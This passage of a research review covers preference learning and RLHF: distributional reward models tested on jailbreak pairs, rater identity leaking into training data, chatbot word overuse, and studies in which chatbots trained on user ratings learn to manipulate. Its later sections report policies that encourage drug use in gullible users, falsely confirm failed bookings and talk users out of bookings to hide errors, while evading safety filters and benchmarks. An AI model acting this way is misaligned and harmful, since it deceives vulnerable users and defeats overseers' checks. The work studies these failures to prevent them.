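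$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

At $k=5$, a user chooses an answer that is better by 0.5 about 92 per cent of the time. The factor is then about 2.5, so every method has a population for which it delivers at most 39 per cent of the possible benefit. RLHF can do worse. Without a limit on drift, its worst-case factor is at least about $k$ when $k$ is large, and with a limit it can grow exponentially in $k$. These worst-case figures don't measure how much a typical chatbot loses.

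Repeated verdicts from the same person can help show how much they care about a choice. Someone who picks the same answer nine times out of ten probably cares more than someone who picks it six times out of ten. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculated how many times each user must repeat a comparison on the same task before a developer can rank models by average benefit. Halving the smallest gap between two models' average benefits roughly quadruples the number of repeats needed with a simple estimator, but adds only a fixed number with the best methods.

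Even so, the data are hard to get. Aiyer and Shao note that LM Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in early 2024, an average of fewer than three each. Their method also needs repeat judgments of the same pair to be independent, so a person who remembers her last answer and gives it again adds nothing. The alternative is to ask each rater about different pairs. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater can be enough to identify the mix of rater types, under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences. This works only if the dataset records which verdicts came from the same person.

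### The experiment on HH-RLHF

Siththaranjan and colleagues first trained reward models on the original HH-RLHF labels, and found that a model trained on both the helpfulness and harmlessness parts could infer from the type of question which standard to apply. Most questions in the helpfulness part were ordinary requests, while most in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke a harmful answer.

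This result appears in an appendix, without figures. When the standard varies with the type of question, a reward model can learn both standards and where each one applies. That was desirable here because the developer wanted dangerous questions judged for harm. But a reward model could also learn that raters don't enforce the dose rule on questions about supplements.

The researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard, so that the question no longer revealed which standard had been applied. They based its prompts on the original raters' instructions. When GPT-3.5 applied the same standard as the original rater, the two agreed 63 per cent of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers had agreed with their crowdworkers. The main results come from this partly relabelled dataset.

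The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an openly available language model, into three reward models, one trained on helpfulness verdicts, one on harmlessness verdicts and one on both. They tested each reward model twice, first on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are questions written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each pair had one answer from ChatGPT and one from Claude, and one of the two had given a safe answer while the other gave a harmful one. The jailbreak rate is how often the reward model scored the harmful answer higher. The second test measured how often the reward model agreed with human raters about which of two answers to a harmless question was more helpful.

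| Reward model | Training verdicts | Jailbreak rate (%) | Accuracy on harmless questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1 | 68.2 |

The harmlessness model almost never preferred the harmful answer, but on ordinary questions it did no better than chance. The helpfulness model preferred the harmful answer about half the time, since an answer that does what the user asked usually looks more helpful than a refusal. The combined model kept most of the accuracy on harmless questions, but it still preferred the harmful answer in a quarter of the pairs.

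Siththaranjan and colleagues explain the 25.1 per cent rate by the Borda count. If the harmful answer wins on helpfulness and the safe one wins on harmlessness, each gets about half the votes when they are compared with each other. Their ranking then depends on how they do against other answers, and a harmful answer that is very helpful can rank higher. The result fits this account but is only a weak test of it, because the theorem doesn't predict a particular rate and a simple blend of the two standards would also give one between 3.7 and 52.4 per cent.

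### Scoring with a spread

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose is distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores. They built two versions. The categorical version assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores. The mean-and-variance version gives each answer a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and predicts that

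$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. Both versions train on the same comparisons as an ordinary reward model, with no labels for the standard or the rater.

A model can learn a spread from comparisons alone because the spread affects how often an answer beats good and bad alternatives. A mediocre answer that all raters agree on beats nearly all bad answers and loses to nearly all good ones. An answer that half the raters love and half hate wins about half the time against both. The two answers may have the same average win rate, but only a wide spread fits the second pattern. More data wouldn't shrink that spread, because it reflects disagreement among raters rather than a shortage of evidence.

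The spread can be used to detect mixed standards across a whole dataset. The measure is the share of variation in scores that the answers themselves explain:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of } \mu \text{ across answers}}{\text{variance of } \mu \text{ across answers} + \text{average of } \sigma^2}$$

A value near 1 means hidden context has little effect. The mean-and-variance version gave 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, in the same order.

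The combined data had the lowest value in both versions, so the measure detected the mixture. But a developer with only one dataset would struggle to interpret its value, because 0.53 came from two standards in one version and a single standard in the other. The measure also can't identify the hidden context, since raters who differed in severity would lower it too.

The researchers used the spread to score individual answers cautiously, replacing each answer's average score with the first percentile of its distribution, which for a bell curve is about $\mu - 2.33\sigma$. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and a refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but the cautious scores are −2.7 and −0.2, so the refusal scores higher. One of the paper's examples follows this pattern. Its prompt asks for an encyclopedia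 article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign.

| Reward model trained on both standards | Jailbreak rate (%) | Accuracy on harmless questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Mean-and-variance, average score | 30.5 | 68.4 |
| Mean-and-variance, cautious score | 20.3 | 66.4 |
| Categorical, average score | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Categorical, cautious score | 13.4 | 66.2 |

Learning a spread of scores didn't help by itself. On average scores, both new versions gave the harmful answer the higher score more often than the ordinary model did, so the improvement came entirely from cautious scoring. The drop from 25.1 to 20.3 per cent amounts to nine of the 187 pairs and could easily be chance. The drop to 13.4 per cent amounts to 22 pairs, which is harder to attribute to chance.

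Cautious scoring penalises whatever raters dispute, which isn't the same as enforcing the stricter standard. Raters also dispute refusals, because these do well on harmlessness and badly on helpfulness. The method worked here because the models learned a wider spread of scores for many of the harmful answers than for the refusals. If strict and lenient raters disagreed as much about sourced doses as about unsourced ones, the method would have no basis for penalising one more than the other.

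All of these tests were run on reward models. Siththaranjan and colleagues expected a chatbot trained with a given reward model to produce the answers that the reward model scores highest, but they did not train such a chatbot. The test pairs also consisted of answers that other chatbots had already written, whereas training pushes a chatbot toward whatever answers score highest.

### Later tests with real disagreement

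GPT-3.5 had created much of the conflict in that experiment. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried the mean-and-variance method on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Even excluding slight preferences, raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs. In a manual analysis, the researchers traced most of the disagreements to things like length, format or an ambiguous question, not to mistakes.

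They measured how well each reward model predicted individual raters' choices, and how well it picked out the pairs on which raters strongly disagreed. The second measure is the probability that, given one disputed and one undisputed pair chosen at random, the model ranks the disputed pair as more disputed, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref (%) | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 (%) | Spotting disputes, MultiPref | Spotting disputes, HelpSteer2 |
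|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 64.8 | 67.8 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Original mean-and-variance | 53.3 | 57.4 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Modified mean-and-variance | 66.4 | 68.4 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

The original method was slightly better than chance at spotting disputes, but much worse than an ordinary reward model at predicting what raters prefer. The modified version also learns from ties and from how strongly raters preferred an answer, and it allows for raters giving similar scores to similar answers. These changes restored its accuracy at predicting preferences, but it was still only modestly good at spotting disputes.

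A bell curve may also be the wrong shape. If half of the raters enforce a rule and half ignore it, the scores should have two peaks, which a mean and variance can't represent. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that human scores often cluster or polarise this way. Its more flexible reward model produced several peaks more often on examples with greater disagreement between raters.

Unlike Siththaranjan and colleagues, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. They used a small Llama model and reward models trained on MultiPref, and measured progress with a larger reward model instead of human judges. The plain mean-and-variance model did about as well as Bradley-Terry at choosing the best of several finished answers. But when they trained the policy against it, answer quality soon fell because the policy had found ways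 to score well without improving. The same happened with a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority verdicts, but not with one trained on the actual split of votes.

A version with extra quality labels for individual answers stayed stable throughout training. Scoring at lower percentiles also helped it choose better finished answers, but Fang and colleagues did not report training a policy on those cautious scores.

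## How a rater's identity gets into the training data

Even after a developer deletes raters' names from a dataset, the questions and answers can contain clues to who the raters were. The founding study of this problem, from 2019, examined people who wrote training examples, whereas raters mostly judge what a model has written.

### Three tests on crowdsourced language data

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three datasets written by paid crowdworkers. In OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, the workers wrote multiple-choice questions about science and everyday knowledge. In MNLI, they read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers trained BERT, a strong language model at the time, to answer the questions and to identify how the MNLI sentences were related.

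The first experiment added each writer's identifier to the input. Accuracy rose on all three datasets, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance (p = 0.12). An identifier contains no information about science, so it can help only if writers have habits that correlate with the right answers. For example, one writer might usually make the correct option the longest.

The researchers then removed the identifiers and trained BERT to recognise each dataset's five most prolific writers from their text alone. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is 1 if the model finds all of a writer's examples and attributes no one else's to that writer. Finally, they tested BERT on groups of five less prolific writers whose work it had not seen in training, and compared its accuracy with that on a random test set of the same size.

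| | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 5,457 | 11,096 | 402,517 |
| Writers | 84 | 132 | 380 |
| Share written by the top five | 53% | 70% | 22% |
| Accuracy without identifiers (%) | 52.2 | 53.6 | 82.9 |
| Accuracy with identifiers (%) | 56.4 | 55.3 | 84.5 |
| F1 for recognising top writers | 0.80 for the most prolific | 0.76 to 0.91 | below 0.5 |
| Change on unseen groups (points) | −23.3 to −12.4 | −9.5 to +6.5 | −4.6 to +2.5 |

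On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell sharply for all five unseen groups. The CommonsenseQA results are harder to interpret, because each group had written only about 45 to 100 questions and the standard deviation across runs was 7 to 11 points.

A model might also do badly on a group's questions just because they are hard. To check this, Geva and colleagues held out one prolific writer at a time, then moved 10, 20 or 30 per cent of her examples into the training set while keeping its size the same. These examples should help more if the model needed to learn her habits than if her questions were just hard. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all the top writers in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, but hardly changed in MNLI.

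A few prolific writers strengthen the effect because the model sees many examples of each one's habits, and learning those habits improves its predictions across much of the dataset. A random test set doesn't reveal the problem, since the same people wrote the test questions. But the effect doesn't depend only on the number of examples per person. The most prolific MNLI writer produced about 38,600, more than the other two datasets combined, and BERT still recognised her poorly. Geva and colleagues suggest that MNLI's size and its more even spread of work made the model less sensitive to individual writers.

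### Patterns from the instructions

Some habits come from the people who write the instructions. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined 14 datasets and found that about 73 per cent of the sample questions in the instructions followed one dominant wording, as did about 61 per cent of the questions crowdworkers then wrote. In Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, 36 per cent of the samples used "What is the name" or similar wording, and the share rose to about 59 per cent in the finished data. For two of the datasets, the dominant wording was much rarer in questions from workers who had seen no samples.

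They then trained models only on examples with the dominant wording. On the six datasets where they tried two sizes of the language model T5, the smaller one averaged 52.6 on test examples with that wording and 44.0 on the rest. The larger one averaged 54.5 and 50.0, so it depended less on the wording.

Hiring more raters won't remove a pattern they all learned from the same instructions. If every example of a good answer about medicines in the instructions ends with "check with your pharmacist", raters might start to treat that line as a sign of quality and overlook a missing source. However, Parmar and colleagues studied what people wrote, not how people judged a model's answers.

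### Three routes into a chatbot's training

A rater's identity can get into the training data through text she writes, the topics or batches she receives, or her conversations with the model. If she only picks between two answers from a model, the data doesn't include her writing habits.

Raters sometimes write answers for a model to imitate. The evidence from Geva and colleagues applies most directly to these answers, because BERT could identify a writer from a sentence or two. Modern chatbots are trained on far more text from far more people. They may still keep one person's habits, but this is conjecture, and the MNLI results suggest that scale dilutes such habits.

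**Topics and batches.** A topic can reveal a rater's standard, as with Ruth and sports supplements. This also happens when people judge answers to their own questions. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions and prefer more technical answers.

They tested the problem on HH-RLHF, with the opposite-standard labels that Siththaranjan and colleagues had added. They told each reward model which standard to use, and varied how often that standard matched the type of question during training. The type of question fully predicted the standard at 100 per cent, the rate in the original dataset, and did not predict it at all at 50 per cent.

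| Training examples where standard matches question type | Ordinary model, matched test pairs (%) | Ordinary model, mismatched test pairs (%) | Adversarial model, mismatched test pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9 | 60.0 | 63.7 |
| 90% | 64.2 | 55.9 | 58.9 |
| 100% | 64.1 | 54.9 | 53.5 |

As the match grew closer, the ordinary model got better at matched pairs and worse at mismatched ones, where it ended not far above chance. The adversarial model has separate outputs for the two standards and a penalty for storing clues about which one applies. This design helped when a tenth of the training examples were mismatched, but not when none were. No design can recover a comparison that is missing from the data, so a developer would do better to send some of Ruth's supplement answers to Ines and Tomas.

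This experiment used two standards and partly machine-made verdicts, so it is an inference that an individual rater's leniency gets into the training data through her batches in the same way.

Many raters chat with a model and then judge its replies. The record of a rater's verdict may then also include her spelling, interests and job, and a reward model could learn that users who write in a certain way accept drug doses given without a source. Experiments with simulated users have tested whether a policy would act on such cues.

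The best evidence from real conversations points the other way. *The State of HUMAINE*, a report by the rater-recruitment company Prolific, covers 23,707 people in Britain and the United States who each talked to pairs of chatbots and chose a winner. The report's predictive models picked the winner from the conversation about 66 per cent of the time, and did equally well on people whose votes had not been in the training data, so they can't have depended on recognising individuals.

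But those people cast only about two decisive votes each, so a model could learn almost nothing about any one of them. The main predictors also used measures such as length, flattery and quality instead of the full text. A small team of raters who each judge thousands of conversations would be closer to OpenBookQA, where one person wrote 24 per cent of the questions.

### Did human feedback teach chatbots to "delve"?

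A taste that many raters share can enter the reward model without any of these routes, as part of the average. The best-known suspected case is chatbots' frequent use of words such as "delve" and "intricate". Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, found that "delves" became nearly 70 times as common in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024. They identified 21 words that had spread for no obvious reason and that ChatGPT-3.5 used more than human authors did.

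To test whether raters might have caused this, Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between two versions of an abstract, one with several of the words and one with none. Overall, participants had no clear preference, but when "delve" appeared in the first sentence, they chose the other version about 58 per cent of the time. Juzek and Ward suspect that people had already learned to associate the word with AI. They also think that forcing ChatGPT to use the words made some abstracts worse.

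Juzek and Ward improved the design in a second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), in which two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continued the same 9,853 abstracts. The base version had only learned to predict text, while the instruct version had also received later training, including on preferences. "Underscore" appeared about 4 times per million words in the base version's text and 125 times in the instruct version's.

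The researchers then had the instruct version write hundreds of variants of each of 50 abstracts and scored each variant by how many of the model's favoured words it contained. They picked 30 pairs of similar length with a large difference in score. This time they recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because AI companies often hire raters there. Of these people, 90 per cent were in Africa. The researchers excluded nearly half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, which left 4,039 choices. Participants preferred the version with more of the favoured words 52.4 per cent of the time.

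A preference that small could still matter, since at $\beta = 0.1$ the ideal policy would multiply the odds of the preferred version by about 2.6. But the result could easily be chance. Juzek and Ward's main test (p < 0.01) treats the 4,039 choices as independent, although each person made up to 20 of them. Their second analysis allows for this, but it tests whether the rate differs from zero, not from 50 per cent. Its standard error works out at about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4 per cent is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split.

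Not all the individual words fit the theory either. "Nuanced" had the largest relative increase between the two Llama versions, but when the high-scoring abstract in a pair contained that word, participants chose that abstract only 46.6 per cent of the time. The study also can't show how raters react to "delve", because the researchers had removed every variant containing any of the 21 words on their earlier list.

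Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, extended the comparison to six families of models and added the human authors' text. Some overuse begins before any rater is involved. The share of 50-word samples containing "suggest" was already about 10 percentage points higher for the base models than for people, and it was much the same for the instruct models. Overuse of "furthermore", "additionally" and "crucial" appeared mainly in the instruct models.

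Juzek and colleagues attribute that later increase to preference learning. But instruct models also learn from example answers, and the preferences may come from a language model instead of people. Human raters' taste is still a plausible cause of some of the overuse, though comparing base and instruct models can't separate its effect from that of the rest of the later training.

### Raters from particular countries

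Juzek and Ward checked collections of English from around the world, most of them about a million words long, and found no variety in which the 21 words were especially common. This doesn't support the more specific claim that chatbots say "delve" because Nigerian raters do. As Juzek and Ward noted in their first study, the journalist Alex Hern had suggested in the *Guardian* in 2024 that the word was more common in Nigerian English.

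Juzek and Ward's experiments can't show whether a preference for certain words depends on where raters live, because neither compared raters from different countries. A preference among African participants might be equally strong among raters in Ohio. Juzek and Ward list age, location, dialect and the rating task itself as possible explanations. People who skim unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality wherever they live.

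Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, looked for a direct effect of raters' nationality. Scale AI, which supplies raters, closed its platform to workers in Nigeria between the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Chooi assumes that Meta used the platform, so Nigerian raters would have helped train only the earlier model. He compared how often pairs of neighbouring words appeared in the models' answers, in Nigerian English and in American English. Later training moved Llama 2 closer to Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 further away. For example, Llama 2 came to avoid contractions such as "it's", which are less common in formal Nigerian English.

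"Delve" itself doesn't follow that pattern. After later training, Llama 3.1's answers contained 12 word pairs with "delve" and Llama 2's contained 7, in slightly less text. If Nigerian raters had been the main cause, Llama 2 should have used the word more than Llama 3.1 did. The counts are too small to prove anything, as Chooi says, and the Nigerian sample had only 5 such pairs, which could come from three uses.

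The broader shift in style has other possible causes too. The two models learned from different example answers, and the Nigerian and American texts may differ in subject as well as dialect. A cleaner test would train identical copies of a model, each on verdicts from a different country, with the same questions, instructions and pay.

### Holding out whole raters

A developer can test a reward model on ratings from people whose ratings were not in its training data to find out whether it has learned a general standard or the habits of particular raters. Developers usually hold out individual examples instead, so the same raters appear in both the training and test data.

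*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of test matters. The researchers used 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people judging texts for qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and safety. They trained Llama 3 8B, with the kind of output layer that reward models use, to predict each person's rating. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the rater's identifier or their age, gender, race and education.

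When the model was tested on new texts judged by raters from the training data, the rater identifier improved predictions a great deal and the demographic details improved them somewhat. When the raters were new, neither helped. Most of the earlier benefit from demographics came from raters whose combination of traits was unique, so the details worked like an identifier. A developer who tested on new texts but not new raters might have concluded that the model had learned how different social groups judge.

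Accuracy may drop on new raters because their examples are harder. To check, the developer can repeat the method of Geva and colleagues by moving a tenth of the new raters' verdicts into training and testing on the rest. A sharp rise in accuracy suggests that the model had to learn those raters' habits. Small groups of raters give erratic results, so it helps to repeat the test with several groups.

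Testing a model on held-out raters requires a record of who gave each verdict and enough overlap between raters' topics. If Ruth judged every answer about sports supplements, holding her out also removes the topic from training, and the model may fail because its training data included no questions about creatine. Holding out raters also can't reveal a habit that all the raters picked up from the same instructions. To find such a habit, a developer would need a test group of raters who had learned the rule from different sample answers.

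## Simulated users, a few of whom are easily manipulated

A chatbot often has earlier messages from the users who rate it, or stored notes about them. If some users reward bad answers, the chatbot could learn to give bad answers only to them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, with language models playing the users. They call a user "gameable" if a chatbot can win a good rating from that user by harmful means.

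### Four kinds of conversation

| Setting | The user's situation | Bad answer that can earn a good rating |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Feels tempted by drinking, gambling, theft or a similar habit, and confides in a therapy chatbot | Encouragement |
| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, table or event ticket, but the chatbot's booking tool fails | A claim that the booking went through |
| Action advice | Hesitates over doing something harmful for the first time, such as smoking | A nudge to do it |
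| Political questions | Asks a question that reveals their politics | Strong agreement, however extreme the view |

The policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already received safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 conversation openings, so the policy never trained on the same one twice.

Another language model then played the user and rated the policy's answers from 1 to 10. Its prompt described what the user wanted. When tempted to overspend, exploitable users wanted the chatbot to affirm the decision, and other users wanted it to advise against overspending. The researchers therefore decided in advance who was exploitable. The experiment can show what a policy learns if some people rate chatbots this way, but not whether people do.

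In each round of training, the researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as a thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs down, and discarded the rest. They used this method because language models were very bad at giving only an occasional thumbs up or down when asked directly.

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation then trained the policy to give more answers like the first group and fewer like the second. This algorithm learns from single answers marked good or bad, which suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because a user normally sees only one answer to each question. The updated policy held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until the average rating stopped rising.

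### When every user was exploitable

Before training, the policy behaved well in almost all conversations, except for some in the action-advice setting and a tendency to agree with users about politics. When all the users were exploitable, harmful behaviour rose in all four settings within a few rounds, even though it often went directly against the model's safety training. The trained policy told a chef with a history of heroin use that a small hit before a food critic's visit was a great idea. It told a transplant patient that skipping one dose of medication wouldn't make much difference, and told a couple that it had booked their anniversary dinner although the reservation system was down. Three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

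Some of the settings made this easy. In booking, the policy's instructions said that users would not know about an error unless the policy mentioned it, and the rating model's instructions said that the user "doesn't like errors". In action advice, users who took the harmful action had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) called that arrangement unrealistic in the first version of their paper.

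### Two exploitable users in every hundred

Probably not everyone who confides a gambling problem wants encouragement, so the researchers ran therapy talk again with a mixture of users. Each conversation opened with notes on the user's age, job, history and character. The notes implied that exploitable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions.

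When only 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the policy still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the other 98 per cent appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of exploitable users fell.

Williams and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of a user called Mateo, who has shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife, and wants help with his anger. The versions differ only in the character traits in his notes. When the notes described him as independent, the policy praised his courage in admitting the problem and offered to explore its causes. When they described him as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that his wife needed to be more submissive.

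The researchers also examined a policy trained on simulated users, 10 per cent of whom were exploitable. When a user with no notes asked about trying methamphetamine, the policy advised strongly against it. It recommended the drug when the notes included two lines saying that the user depended on the chatbot's guidance and treated its words as absolute truth.

### Why so few users are enough

Suppose an honest answer earns a rating of 0.6 from everyone, while a flattering answer earns 1 from exploitable users and 0.1 from the rest. Let $p$ be the share of users who are exploitable. A policy that can't tell users apart has to treat them all alike, so flattery earns an average of

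$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0.1 = 0.1 + 0.9p$$

This exceeds 0.6 only when $p$ is above 5/9, or about 56 per cent. A policy that can tell users apart can flatter the exploitable ones and stay honest with everyone else. It gains 0.4 in each conversation with an exploitable user, however rare those users are.

| What the policy does | Average rating, 2% exploitable | Average rating, 60% exploitable |
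|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Flatters everyone | 0.118 | 0.640 |
| Flatters only exploitable users | 0.608 | 0.840 |

When 2 per cent of users are exploitable, targeting them raises the average rating by only 0.008, which a developer watching that average would probably miss. But the policy can adjust its answers to each kind of user separately. In the ideal solution to the RLHF objective with $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of flattering an exploitable user rise by a factor of $e^{0.4/0.1}$, or about 55, and the odds of flattering anyone else fall by a factor of $e^{0.5/0.1}$, or about 148, regardless of $p$.

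Real training needs enough examples to learn from, but 2 per cent of a million ratings is still 20,000. Keeping only extreme ratings can also give exploitable users more influence. If 3 of the 160 conversations in a batch (about 2 per cent) are with exploitable users, and those users give their highest ratings to flattery, their conversations could make up 3 of the 10 that count as a thumbs up, or 30 per cent of the positive examples.

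### Cues that do not mention gullibility

A note that calls a user gullible almost states outright that the user is exploitable. The researchers therefore tried four other ways of distinguishing the two groups, this time with half of the users exploitable.

| What distinguished exploitable users | What the policy learned |
|---|---|
| Notes showed a liking for red instead of blue | Targeted them, and learned to do so faster than with notes about gullibility |
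| No notes, but fairly clear differences in the opening message | Targeted them, again faster |
| No notes, and only subtle differences in the opening message | Struggled when it had one turn, but had no trouble with two |
| Identical openings, so only later replies could differ | Behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% with others |

A liking for red has nothing to do with gullibility, but the policy learned to connect the two from the ratings alone. A cue therefore doesn't have to look like a weakness to anyone reading the notes. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may even have slowed learning by making the model more careful and so less likely to try a harmful answer.

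In the last row, the policy had to guess which users were exploitable, and it behaved harmfully with a fifth of the users who would have preferred good advice. With the ratings in the example above, flattery has a higher expected rating than good advice whenever the chance that a particular user is exploitable is more than 56 per cent, or odds of 5 to 4. If half of all users are exploitable, a cue only has to be 1.25 times as common among them as among other users to reach those odds. If 2 per cent are exploitable, it has to be about 61 times as common ($1.25 \times 98/2$).

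A note that calls the user gullible could be a strong enough cue, but a slightly needy tone almost certainly isn't. The four follow-up tests all used an even split of users, so they don't show that a policy could pick out 2 per cent of users from subtle cues. The published paper acknowledges that the incentive to target people depends partly on how easy they are to identify.

### Visible and invisible raters

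The same arithmetic applies to paid raters. Suppose Ruth rates answers like an exploitable user, Ines and Tomas rate like everyone else, and the developer assigns answers to the three at random. The policy then has no information about which answers Ruth will rate. Flattery gets an average rating of 0.4 across the three raters and honest answers get 0.6, so the policy does better with honest answers.

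Now suppose Ruth types her own questions and often mentions that she is training for a marathon, so the policy can distinguish her from the others. It can earn 1 from her by flattering people who mention marathons, and 0.6 from Ines and Tomas by being honest with everyone else. Ruth's ratings are the same as before, but now they teach the policy to flatter her. The policy might then also flatter real users who mention marathons.

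Williams and colleagues point out that a model generally has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters as a whole. The main exception they give is raters who converse with the model, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did when producing the HH-RLHF data.

Hiding raters' identities doesn't protect against weaknesses that they all share. Carroll, the second author, draws the same distinction in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiments. He says that information about a particular rater lets a model exploit that rater's own weaknesses, whereas a model will learn about common weaknesses from the feedback itself. For example, no user could see that the booking confirmations were false, so the policy didn't need information about the particular user. A small amount of malicious feedback can also spread false information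 to all of a model's users, according to *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), and that doesn't require a cue to the rater either.

### Added safety data and filtering

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to mix examples from HH-RLHF or PKU-SafeRLHF into every round of training. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up to three quarters of the training data. This may be because the added data contained few conversations like the harmful ones. A policy can learn to refuse requests for weapons and still encourage a lonely user to gamble.

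The second remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and veto the harmful ones before training. The researchers tried a general instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the vetoed conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harm but didn't eliminate it, and no version was clearly the best.

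The filter failed in two ways. In booking and action advice, it missed subtle manipulation. The policy stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking. When the ticket system for a film festival failed, the policy told a user that watching subtitles for several films could be tiring and suggested starting with a shorter film or a trailer. The filter missed this kind of answer even though the error was visible to it and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception.

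In therapy talk and political questions, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations. The policy still learned to produce them, even though it had trained only on borderline answers that the filter judged harmless. A likely explanation is that the more encouraging of those answers still received higher ratings, so the policy learned to be even more encouraging. If so, a filter would have to catch every harmful answer and also prevent slightly worse answers from regularly outscoring slightly better ones.

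Carroll compares the process to whack-a-mole, because removing one manipulative behaviour leaves the incentive for others in place. The filter is also a grader with its own false positives, and the policy trains on whatever it lets through.

### What standard tests missed

The researchers ran the trained models on three public tests. The first measures how much a model's quiz answers change when the user suggests an answer. The second measures how much the model's feedback on a poem, argument or solution changes when the user says they like it or wrote it. The third measures how often at least one of 25 attempts to complete a sentence is toxic. Higher scores are worse on all three.

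| Model | Sycophancy in quiz answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxic completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users exploitable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% exploitable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with HH-RLHF data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Action advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

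The model that targeted 2 per cent of users scored about the same as it had before training. This is unsurprising, because the test questions didn't include notes about a gullible user, and the model behaved well without such notes. The model trained with added safety data scored better than the untrained model on every test, although it remained harmful in therapy conversations. A developer who relied on these scores would have concluded that adding safety data had worked.

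A test can detect targeting only if it includes the cue that marks a user as easily manipulated. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting the model's answers in the kinds of conversation it was trained on, which usually only the developer can do. Another language model could recognise the harm in therapy conversations and political questions, but it often missed the subtler manipulation in the other two settings.

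The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before answering. For one exploitable user with a spending problem, it wrote that she was highly influenced by its opinions and that it would use this to its advantage. More often, it argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. A developer could search such text for references to a user's traits, though a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reaches its answer.

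### A later test on eleven models

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) adapted three of the four settings, leaving out booking. The study used group relative policy optimisation to train 11 chatbot models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the users were exploitable, so the study didn't retest the 2 per cent result.

In therapy talk, the notes again described the user's character. In the other two settings, the policy had to infer who was exploitable from how they wrote. When asking for action advice, exploitable users sought validation, and when asking political questions, they sounded more entrenched in their views. The researchers scored answers for harmful encouragement or political agreement, then calculated the gap between the average scores for exploitable and other users. The table shows how this gap correlated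 with model size. A correlation of 1 would mean that every larger model had a larger gap, and −1 would mean that every larger model had a smaller one.

| Setting | How the policy could identify exploitable users | Correlation between model size and gap |
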